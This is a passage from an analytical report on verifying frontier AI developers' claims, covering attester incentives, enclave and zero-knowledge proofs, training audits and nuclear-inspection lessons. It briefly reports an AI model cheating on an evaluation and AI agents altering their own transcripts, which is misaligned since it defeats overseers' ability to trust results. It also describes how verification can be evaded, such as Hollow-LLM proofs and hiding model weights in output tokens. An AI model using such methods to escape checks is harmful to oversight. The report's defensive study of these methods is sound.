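Around the start of October 2026, between Altman's promise and the contracts, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI. He says the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and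 he denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found that all three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full, the company also says it uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their open letter. It denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns and says it prefers to keep employment matters private. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s first report, in which unnamed sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

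Both sides agree that the stated reason was the handling of information, but they disagree about whether it was the true reason and whether the three did anything wrong. Outsiders can't settle these disagreements without knowing what the three allegedly shared. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far, since OpenAI named METR as one of four assessors in November.

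The dispute matters for attestation because employees can tell an attester about a discarded test run or a rented cluster that isn't in any document. Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, employees who don't know which conversation led to a colleague losing his job will probably say less to outsiders. The November terms may make them more cautious. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

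### Five remedies

Whistleblower protection would raise the chance that someone exposes a false statement, including one about records the attester never saw. OpenAI has a policy that protects employees' right to raise AI safety issues (OpenAI, 2026). But under a company policy, the employer decides whether an employee raised a concern or leaked a secret. A law could give that decision to a court, but it would need to cover conversations with an attester, because whistleblower laws often protect only reports to a regulator or a superior.

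Legal liability would raise the penalty by letting people who relied on a false attestation sue the attester, but the attester can pay only what it owns. If a court orders a nonprofit with $2 million to pay $20 million, the real penalty is close to $2 million plus the loss of its reputation. Insurance would help victims recover their money, though it would also weaken the deterrent unless insurers charged careless attesters more. Penalties on developers can also be too small. The Illinois maximum of $1 million for a first violation would not deter a developer from a violation worth more than $1 million to it, even if the state were certain to find out.

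Central funding would reduce the attester's gain from lying, because its income would no longer depend on the developer. It would also be cheap. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that an audit with real testing costs $1 million or more, so a pool for the six companies that signed the White House accord would need at least $6 million a year, plus $1.2 million to repeat a fifth of the work. The main risk is setting the fee too low, which would give attesters a reason to skip work, as Gujarat's old prices did.

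A clearinghouse, an office that stands between developers and attesters, would take the choice of attester away from the developer. It could hold the money, assign the jobs and set one standard for access. It could also compare reports from different clients, which is how the repeated text in the Delve files was found. However, few organisations can do this work, and some have conflicts with particular developers. Six audits a year are also too few for Gujarat's sampling method, since a 20% rate would mean repeating about one audit a year. The office would do better to back-check a random fifth of the claims within every audit.

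Companies have resisted this kind of change in other industries. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to complex bonds, but the final law ordered only a study of the idea. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

Accreditation is probably the easiest remedy to introduce, and California has already chosen it for its independent verification organisations. It can exclude incompetent attesters and gives the others a licence they could lose. But Gujarat's auditors were accredited throughout, under rules that covered degrees, certificates and how long a firm could keep a client, and they still reported 29% of readings falsely. Accreditation deters false reporting only if someone checks the auditors' work and is willing to revoke their licences.

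### Accountants or AI testers

An accreditation body would also have to decide who qualifies as an attester. Accounting firms argue that they already have the rules others are trying to write. An accountant may not hold shares in a client whose claims the firm attests to, or accept a fee that depends on the result. The profession also has assurance levels and peer reviews, and a state board can withdraw an accountant's licence. Desai, for example, makes this argument in criticising the White House accord.

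These are sensible rules, and no comparable body can take away an AI tester's licence. But the firms that make this argument would gain a large new market if lawmakers adopted their rules. Their own system also lets the client choose and pay the auditor, and it did not stop EY from approving Wirecard's accounts for years.

Technical evaluators can argue that an attester has to understand the evidence. An accountant could confirm METR's arithmetic for GPT-5.6 Sol without noticing that the model had cheated. In the Hugging Face case, an auditor who accepted the transcripts as genuine would have missed that the agents had altered some of them. But evaluators have their own interests. Access to unreleased models helps their research, and some may later want jobs at the companies they assess. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors do include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

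Accounting firms and technical evaluators could share the work. Financial auditors already use outside specialists to value property or pension obligations, but remain responsible for the opinion they sign. In the same way, an accounting firm could check whether the developer had handed over every run and whether the records came directly from their source, while technical evaluators read the transcripts and repeated the tests. Someone other than the developer would still have to choose both.

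## Replacing the attester's word with cryptographic or hardware proof

Better rules for choosing and paying attesters make honest statements more likely, but readers still have to trust someone. Engineers are trying to replace some of that trust with a signature from a chip or a calculation that readers can check themselves. These methods work best for test results and for showing which model answered a customer. Most methods for verifying training compute exist only as designs.

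### Testing a model inside an enclave

Sealed execution lets the attester keep its test questions secret and the developer protect its model file during an evaluation. It relies on an enclave, a closed-off part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change what runs there.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a prototype for AI evaluations. It works in three stages:

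1. Loading. The enclave starts from a public software image and creates a new pair of keys. The hardware then signs a message containing a fingerprint of that software and the new public key. This is hardware attestation. The developer and the auditor check the message, and each encrypts its files so that only this enclave can open them. The developer sends the model, and the auditor sends the questions and the grading code.
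2. Testing. The enclave decrypts the files and runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the model and the grading code from interfering with the rest of the system. It releases one overall score.
3. Signing. The hardware signs a second message that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the grading code. The enclave publishes this message in a public log.

Customers can then use the model through another enclave, which stops if the model's hash does not match the one in the log. With such a system, Meta could not have presented its Chatbot Arena score as a rating of the Llama 4 Maverick model it released, because the tested and released models had different hashes.

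The second message proves that this file, given these questions, produced this score. It provides no evidence that the questions were good or that the model hadn't seen them in training. A developer might also run the test in ten enclaves and log only the best result, so an attester should still compare the log with the bill for the enclaves.

For the prototype, Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which run on ordinary processors instead of GPUs. They sent a small Llama model 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, including the general-knowledge test MMLU.

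| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor with enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor without enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU without enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Each token cost about 48 times as much on an ordinary processor with an enclave as on a GPU. The paper's summary gives a ratio of 21.7, but that is for the ordinary processor without the enclave. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and the rest of the difference comes from not using a GPU. The accuracy is lower mainly because the ordinary processors ran a compressed version of the model. At 1.84 tokens a second, the 40 million tokens assumed earlier for one run of the 200-task coding test would take about eight months.

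Some newer GPUs support enclaves, which make the slowdown from sealed execution much smaller. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements on an H100 in which an enclave reduced speed by 2.9% with 64 requests at a time and by 15.4% with one. Model size may be a bigger obstacle than speed. The largest models need several GPUs, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that these enclaves could not yet span more than one.

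Everyone who relies on the score has to trust the company that made the hardware, which in the prototype was also the cloud company running it. Anyone who obtained the hardware's signing key could sign a score for a test that never took place. Researchers have also published weaknesses in several commercial enclaves, so anyone relying on a score should ask whether the enclave used had the latest security fixes. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers and letting readers choose which signature to trust, but a single broken enclave would then be enough to leak the model or the questions.

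### Proving a reply with FlashProve

A cryptographic proof is a file that lets anyone check by calculation that a stated computation was done, without relying on a chip maker's honesty. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the secret inputs. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that produces zero-knowledge proofs for replies from large language models. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses roughly 17 billion of them for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main measurements.

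The provider first commits to the model's weights (its parameters) by publishing a 6.5-megabyte file calculated from them. This takes about 39 minutes, and the commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests. After the model answers a request, the provider calculates a proof, which is 18.78 megabytes for a 1,024-token request. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply, and the check fails if the reply came from different weights. The check takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one, and needs no GPU.

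A simple example shows why checking can be so much cheaper than computing. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives a third table, *C*. If each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, repeating the multiplication takes a billion small multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of 1,000 numbers, *r*, and test whether:

*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*

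This takes only three million multiplications. If any entry in *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. FlashProve's proofs are far more elaborate because they cover a whole model and hide its weights, but they also use random checks to catch errors.

The two sides match only if the arithmetic is exact, but AI chips round their results. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that up to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can change with the number of requests they are handling.

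FlashProve proves a separate version of the model that uses only integers and always picks the highest-scoring next token. Commercial services mostly use rounded arithmetic and often choose at random among the likely tokens. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that Anthropic's team found the integer model's first choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At the lower rate, if the differences were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the team compared 192 ordinary replies with the integer model's first choices, and none matched at every position.

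An honest provider therefore can't simply add FlashProve to its existing service. It would have to serve customers the integer version or use a looser setting that tolerates some mismatches. The looser setting provides weaker evidence because a reply that passes may have come from somewhere else.

A valid proof may also cover less than the customer thinks. FlashProve checks only one token of the reply by default, although checking all of them took no longer in Anthropic's tests. The customer also needs to get the commitment from someone trustworthy, because a provider could commit to a cheap model, label it as an expensive one, and then produce a valid proof for every reply. An attester who has evaluated the model can help by publishing the model's commitment along with its score.

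### What FlashProve costs, and two alternatives

FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100. Per GPU, it takes about 72 times as long as vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, to process the same prompts, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load Anthropic tested. Proving one request in a hundred would still use almost three-quarters as much GPU time as processing all hundred prompts. FlashProve takes about 9 seconds on average to prove 1,000 tokens, which is much faster than an earlier system, VerInf. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove the same number of tokens with the same model.

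FlashProve is probably cheap enough for a one-off evaluation. At 110 tokens a second, proving the 40 million tokens in one run of the 200-task test would take about 100 GPU-hours, or $200 at $2 an hour. The main obstacle is that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, while each task in this test would use about 200,000. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed combining proofs of individual answers into an attestation of a score. That should now be practical for short questions, if the developer agrees to have the integer version of the model evaluated.

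Solberg's own system, Sable, covers a whole reply, including the random choice of tokens. It proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. Sable also uses integers, and its model's top-ranked token matched the 16-bit model's at only 86.3% of positions. The effect on test scores may be small, since integer versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the 16-bit versions on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits auditors working with openly available models.

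Song, an independent researcher, has tried to avoid integers altogether with FlashProve-Next, which checks a random sample of the ordinary service's calculations and allows for rounding errors. With its default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would require about 6.6 times the resources for each proof. A proof for a very small model already takes about 103 times as long as producing the reply, so Song suggests proving no more than 1% of replies.

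### Re-running recorded training steps

No existing enclave or proof system can handle a 53-day run on 10,000 chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed checking parts of a run instead. Software on the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights, and the developer would keep enough records to show how training had produced those weights. Inspectors would later collect snapshots from a sample of chips and repeat parts of the training. Officials would also track chips through the supply chain.

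Training is a long series of steps. In each step, software uses a batch of data to adjust the model's weights slightly. Suppose the developer sends the attester a hash of the weights after every step. When training ends, the attester picks a step at random, and the developer supplies the weights from just before that step and the batch of data used in it. The attester re-runs the step, hashes the resulting weights, and compares that hash with the one the developer sent during training. The developer cannot invent a history afterwards, because the attester already has the hashes.

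If the run took a million steps and the developer falsified 1% of them, re-running 300 random steps would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one falsified step. In the example of 10,000 H100s, those 300 steps would take about 3,800 chip-hours, or $7,600 at the same $2 an hour.

Limited storage increases the computation needed for this check. Keeping a million copies of the example model's 400-gigabyte file would require 400,000 terabytes. If the developer keeps one copy for every 1,000 steps, the attester has to repeat about 500 steps on average to reach each one it chose. Checking 300 steps would take about 15% of the original computation. Keeping a copy for every 100 steps lowers this to about 1.5%, but requires 4,000 terabytes. The attester could also choose the steps during training, while the developer still has the recent weights.

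Rounding errors cause trouble here too. If the attester's chips add the same numbers in a different order, the new weights will differ very slightly from the recorded ones, and their hash will be completely different. The attester could compare the weights themselves and accept small differences, but a developer could then hide deliberate changes within the tolerance. The alternative is to make the chips add in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that this slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by between 1.6% and 8.2%. Larger runs often split single layers across several chips, and fixing the order of communication between those chips reduces bandwidth by 64% to 89% with current software.

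A developer could also submit a genuine run and lie about how much computation it took. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do this. The hardest to counter is to submit code containing useless calculations that the chips never performed. The chip-hours claimed for those calculations would then be free for a hidden run.

### The 36-month estimate

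To re-run a step, the attester normally has to see the weights and the data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would replace this with a zero-knowledge proof of the actual rounded arithmetic. Before training, the developer would publish hashes of the model's design, its starting weights and its data. During training, the chips would hash some of their intermediate results, and a device on the network would record hashes of the messages between servers. The attester would then choose steps at random. For each one, the developer would repeat the calculation and prove that it matched both sets of hashes.

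The network device matters because the developer supplies all the chips' hashes and could invent a consistent set for a run that never happened. In the stronger version of the design, the auditor owns and installs this device.

The same system could enforce a compute limit. The developer would commit in advance to a maximum, such as 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and every proof would add that step's operations to a running total. Once the total passed the maximum, the developer could not produce a valid proof.

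Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept is possible within about 36 months, which would be around mid-2029. They expect it to add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Baker and colleagues had put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for training at about 500,000 times. Most of the reduction comes from checking random samples instead of the whole calculation. The paper lists thirteen open problems:

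| Area | What researchers still have to find |
|---|---|
| Proofs | A better way to check large multiplications than sampling their entries; cheaper proofs of each rounded operation; a proof of backpropagation, the backward calculation in training, for a model with at least a million parameters |
| Repeatable arithmetic | A fixed-order version of the attention calculation that adds less than 5%; proofs that work across different types of chip |
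| Independent records | An open-hardware device that can record network traffic at full speed; a standard way to match that traffic to the numbers in the model; a way to check what happens inside a server; a way to tell faulty chips from cheating |
| Coverage | Methods for models that use only some of their parameters for each token; for reinforcement learning; for training across several data centres; and for converting ordinary training code into the required description |

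The proof of backpropagation is the riskiest part, because its failure would force a redesign of the system. The paper says nobody has demonstrated such a proof at this size, yet its survey includes a system that proved training for networks with tens of millions of parameters. Presumably the claim covers only proofs of rounded arithmetic, since the earlier systems all used exact arithmetic.

The 36-month timetable looks optimistic because no one has built the whole system, the cost figures are mostly estimates, and the work depends on several research communities making progress at once. The first version would cover only the initial training of models that use all their parameters for every token, which leaves out many leading models and all reinforcement learning. Even if it were finished on time, it couldn't prove that a typical leading model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

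### Limiting what leaves a data centre

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes tapping every cable that carries information into or out of a cluster, without changing the chips. The taps would record hashes of the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the original data behind any hash for checking in a secure facility. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

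*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 proposal, aims to make hidden work useless by limiting how much data can secretly leave a monitored data centre. A developer that secretly trains a model there has to get it out before anyone can use it elsewhere, and could try to hide it in the answers the centre sends to customers. The auditor therefore picks answers at random and asks the developer to show that an approved model, given the recorded inputs, would have produced nearly the same text. A closer match leaves less room for hidden data.

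The room for hidden data can be estimated. Let *e* be the share of tokens that the recalculation gets wrong and *V* the number of possible tokens. Each token can then carry at most about this many hidden bits:

−*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*) + *e* log₂ *V*

Suppose the centre sends out a million tokens a second and *V* is 100,000. Without any check, each token could carry 16.6 bits, and someone could smuggle out a 400-gigabyte model in about two days. If the recalculation gets 1% of tokens wrong, each token can carry about 0.25 bits, and smuggling out the same model would take five months. At 0.1%, it would take more than three and a half years.

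Small files would still get out quickly, with one megabyte taking about half a minute even at 0.25 bits per token. The architecture is still a proposal, with only a sketch of how to build a prototype. Anyone who could walk into the building could also copy the 400 gigabytes onto a portable drive and carry it out.

### Why someone still has to look

Every method in this section covers only the computation or traffic that reaches it, and the resulting gaps depend on which claim the relying party cares about.

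| Claim | What a proof or signature could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| This reply came from the tested model | The reply matches the committed weights | Whether the commitment belongs to the tested model |
| The model scored 50% on this test | One run on one file produced this score | Other runs, and whether the model had seen the questions |
| Training took 8 × 10^24 FLOP | The recorded steps add up to this total | Further training of the same model elsewhere |
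| No run exceeded 10^25 FLOP | Each submitted run was smaller | Every run the developer did not submit |

An attester could fill the first gap remotely by publishing the tested model's commitment. The last gap is much harder to fill, because a developer can train on unlisted chips and never produce a proof. Compute accounting and location checks also miss those chips. Power measurements might reveal undeclared work in a known building, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) treats it as an open question how well they can limit an operator who is trying to cheat.

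A valid proof can also mislead about compute. Song describes an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider commits to a large model whose weights are mostly zeros or follow a simple pattern. The provider can then prove its replies after doing far less work than the model's size suggests. A relying party therefore should not treat such proofs as evidence of how much computation was done.

Hardware signatures need physical security as well as an honest chip maker, because someone with unsupervised access to a machine can try to extract its key or change its wiring. Network taps depend on people even more directly, because the auditor has to tap every cable. If a cluster has ten cables and the auditor taps only nine, the operator can send a hidden model out through the tenth, even if the records from the other nine are perfect.

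*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, makes physical access control and inspection a prerequisite for its entire verification system. Guards or sensors would constantly monitor who enters the data centre, which devices they touch, the cables to the taps and the outer perimeter. Inspectors would examine random samples of the other equipment. Cankaya doesn't rely on tamper-evident seals or signing keys alone, and doubts that rival governments would trust commercial chip makers to resist foreign governments or even their own.

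A regulator dealing with an ordinary company could reasonably accept a signature from an established chip maker, but it would still need someone to confirm that the taps cover every cable. This inspection would be easier than current ones because inspectors could check doors and wiring without reading the developer's code or data or examining the inside of any chip.

They would also have to deal with false alarms. Cankaya points out that a hash may fail to match because of cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in memory. If one honest training step in 10,000 produces a mismatch, an attester who checks 300 steps has about a 3% chance of finding at least one mismatch. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, with the developer disclosing more at each stage until they know whether the cause was error or deception.

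## Deciding how much weight an attestation can bear

An honest developer can fail a check because of a stray error, and a violator can pass because the attester looked in the wrong place. A clean attestation should therefore reassure a relying party only to the extent that honest developers are more likely than violators to get one.

### What a clean report does to the odds

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer has broken a compute rule, and then receives a clean attestation from a check that 95% of honest developers pass, but so do 60% of violators. These figures are made up, since nobody has measured the real ones for AI. Out of 1,000 developers like this one, 100 would be violators. Sixty of them would pass, along with 855 of the 900 honest ones. Of the 915 clean reports, 60 would be wrong, so a clean report lowers the chance of a breach from 10% to about 6.6%.

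With a better check that only 10% of violators pass, 10 of 865 reports would be wrong, so the chance of a breach would fall to about 1.2%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answers without the counting. The chance of a breach after a clean report is:

*pv* / (*pv* + (1 − *p*)*h*)

Here *p* is the prior probability of a breach, *v* is the share of violators who pass, and *h* is the share of honest developers who pass.

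| Chance of a breach beforehand | After a clean report, if 60% of violators pass | After a clean report, if 10% of violators pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 39% | 9.5% |

The bottom row might describe a government that thinks there is about a 50% chance that a rival will cheat. After a clean report from the better check, that government is about as worried as the regulator was before any check. To lower its estimate to 1%, it would need a check that only about 1% of violators could pass, while the regulator could reach 1% with a check that almost 9% of them pass.

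Real checks can be much worse than either of these. Under Gujarat's old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did, so at least 88% of the violators must have passed. A clean report therefore lowered the chance that a plant was in violation from 59% to 56% at best.

A second attestation helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. If two attesters work independently and each passes 60% of violators, only 36% of violators will pass both, and two clean reports lower the regulator's estimate of the chance of a violation from 10% to about 4.2%. If both attesters rely on the same job log, a violator who fooled the first will probably fool the second, and the estimate stays close to the 6.6% reached after one clean report.

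A failed check doesn't prove a breach either. With the weaker check, 40 violators and 45 honest developers out of the 1,000 would fail, so slightly more than half of all failures would be false alarms.

An average pass rate can also mislead, because violators who know how the check works will choose a breach it can't detect. Suppose nine violators in ten are careless and always get caught, while the tenth hides a training run on purpose and always passes. The pass rate is still 10% and the remaining doubt is still 1.2%, but every violator who passed hid a training run on purpose.

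How much doubt is tolerable depends on the cost of being wrong. For every 1,000 developers, the better check catches 50 more violators. If each of those 50 breaches would have cost the public $10 million, the better check is worth $500,000 more per developer, which is roughly the extra cost of a deeper audit by the estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing*. If each would have cost $10 billion, it is worth $500 million more per developer, far more than almost any audit would cost.

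### Where a signature and a penalty are enough

There is a good case for counting an attestation based on records as verification in routine regulation. A company that lies to a regulator has to keep the lie going for years, during which departing staff, lawsuits from business partners or the cloud company's invoices could expose it. If the penalties are large enough, few companies will try. Regulators already rely on signed accounts for this reason, and they can usually correct a mistake later by moving the model into the stricter class and fining the developer.

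Penalties help by reducing the number of violators, even if the check gets no better. Suppose the threat of a fine cuts the share of violators from 10% to 2%. Even with the weak check, which 60% of violators pass, the chance that a developer who passes is a violator is then only about 1.3%. That is nearly as low as with the strong check and no fine.

States have sometimes accepted weak evidence on similar grounds. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, and Harack and colleagues attribute this partly to the great powers' belief that secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security. The same governments worked on verification for decades before agreeing to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

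The weak point in this case is later exposure, because a finished model does not show how much compute went into it. Exposure requires a surviving record or a willing witness, so a regulator that plans to rely on attestations should require developers to keep their raw logs for years and should protect employees who talk to the attester. The penalty must also be large enough to deter misreporting, and the Illinois maximum may not be. Under those conditions, a regulator could reasonably treat an attested compute total as verified when sorting models into legal classes.

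### Letting access set the conclusion

A stricter view is that an attester may conclude only as much as its access allows. *Frontier AI Auditing* applies this view through four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of a company's safety and security.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could catch | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months; questions put to several versions of a model, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and paperwork | Undisclosed training runs; any deliberate concealment |
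| AAL-2, moderate | Several months at least; some view of the model's workings, samples of logs, compute allocation records, staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of test results | Anything outside the sample; undisclosed runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision or system | Most concealment; large undisclosed runs, if the compute accounting is good enough | Tampered monitoring equipment or chips; collusion among several parties |
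| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections by separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Auditors at the two lower levels can find mistakes but are much less likely to find fraud. AAL-1 work would not qualify as an audit under the standards of some other professions. According to the proposal, auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take claims about compute use on trust.

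Even an excellent AAL-2 audit provides no evidence about whether a developer claiming "No run exceeded 10^25 FLOP" has hidden a larger run on an unlisted cluster. A developer that has hidden one passes the audit 95% of the time, the same rate as an honest developer, so *v* equals *h* in Bayes' rule and the regulator's 10% doubt stays at 10%.

At AAL-3, auditors could write that "compute accounting confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold," but nobody can do this yet. In January 2026, the proposal's guess was that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon, and that either could cost several million dollars a year. Those dates now look optimistic. Auditors at AAL-3 would be free to examine anything for several years, with funding from someone other than the developer, and the embedded assessments at OpenAI fall far short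 of that.

Two of the proposal's rules would be useful at any level. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. An audit conclusion should also list the conditions it depends on, such as a particular model version, and lapse when they change.

The levels are more useful for judging what an auditor may say about a whole company than for judging a single claim. An attester with invoices directly from the cloud company, meter readings from the power company and no access to the model would hardly reach AAL-1, but could still have strong evidence for a compute total. Another attester might have complete access to the model but know nothing about the developer's rented chips. A relying party should treat the level as a starting point and ask what access the attester had to the records behind the claim.

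### Why rival states need more

Between rival governments, the case against relying on attestations is much stronger. Harack and colleagues argue that a state will reject even an agreement that would benefit both sides if it thinks the other could cheat in secret and gain a serious advantage. If a hidden training run produced a decisive lead in AI, that advantage might be permanent, and no fine could undo it.

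A government can also corrupt sources that a company can't. If the developer is part of a national project, its government could order the developer, the cloud company and the power company to give the same false account, and order a domestic attester to sign it. The rival would then have four documents that all came from one source.

Harack and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart both rule out trusting a rival's word, however well documented, but neither report concludes that verification between rivals is impossible. Harack and colleagues would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where computers could examine sensitive records without revealing them to either side. Scher and Thiergart think on-site inspectors could often substitute for technology that isn't ready. They also expect interviews and whistleblower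 programmes to work well, because these have a long history and can test many kinds of claims.

Even shared hardware would need people to check it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each bloc could build its own security processor for every AI chip, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors would take apart one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a cheat slipped 1,000 tampered devices into production, inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With a single tampered device, the chance would be 0.1%, and one might be enough to smuggle out a powerful model. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect national intelligence agencies to also keep looking for cheating.

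The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, published a more basic objection, that AI is a general-purpose capability and that arms control's method of counting and capping weapons doesn't fit a competition over chips, energy and talent. This objection is about whether a cap would be worth having, not whether inspectors could count chips. A government that wanted only advance warning of large training runs could still find the count useful.

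### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear safeguards are the closest real test of these positions, because inspectors have spent decades comparing governments' declarations with physical evidence. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites and reported no significant diversion of the material under safeguards. But in November 1991, Foreign Office minister Douglas Hogg told the British Parliament that Iraq had got around the safeguards in seeking a nuclear weapon (Hansard, 1991).

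The hidden work was extensive. Over two decades Iraq built 10 major nuclear installations and used more than 20 factories to make equipment for them, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security. Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* cites the inspector David Kay's estimate of about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers on the nuclear side. Newspapers had speculated about secret work for years, but, according to a 1992 IAEA account, no hard information was available.

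When Iraq had to declare its nuclear material after the war, it listed only what it had already declared, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Iraqi staff had buried equipment for enriching uranium, dug it up again and driven it from site to site. At one military camp, they kept inspectors waiting at the front gate while a convoy carrying the equipment left by the back, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

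The IAEA's pre-war visits to Iraq were real inspections by people Iraq did not control, so Iraq is a poor argument for inspection as such. The visits were weak because they started from Iraq's own list. The IAEA (2003) explained that safeguards had worked well for showing that states' declarations were correct, but were limited in showing that they were complete. Inspectors had tacitly assumed that a state's first report left nothing out. An attester that visited every data centre a developer had declared would make the same mistake if it then signed a statement about all the developer's computing.

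The agency changed its method in the 1990s. Under the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that its board approved in 1997, a state declares its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, along with related research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice and take environmental samples elsewhere. Analysts compare the state's declarations with trade records, scientific papers, satellite images and tips from other governments. They draw a conclusion about the country as a whole instead of adding up conclusions about single sites.

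The IAEA words its findings according to this access. For 2024, it concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 75 states that had the protocol in force. It vouched only for declared material in another 61 states with the protocol, where it was still looking for undeclared material, and in 31 states without the protocol. It drew no conclusion for 15 states whose older agreements gave it too little basis for one. The stronger conclusion takes a long time to earn. The EU told the agency's board in June 2026 that the first group still numbered 75, almost three decades after the protocol began.

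The agency can also withhold a conclusion. In January 2026 it warned Iran that, without declarations and access, it would be unable to conclude even that declared material had stayed in peaceful use (IAEA, 2026). By June it had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium there for a year (IAEA, 2026). A relying party should want an AI attester that can say "we cannot tell", though one that depends on a single developer's goodwill would find this much harder.

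Better rules did not remove the need for cooperation. South Africa had secretly built seven nuclear devices and taken them apart by 1991, then invited the IAEA to confirm it. Kelley, who took part in the inspections, explains in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that this was especially difficult because South Africa had also destroyed most of the records. His first lesson is that nobody should destroy evidence before a thorough analysis. The IAEA eventually succeeded because South Africa kept helping. North Korea helped at first, then stopped as problems surfaced, and in 2003 the IAEA still could not say whether North Korea's initial report was complete.

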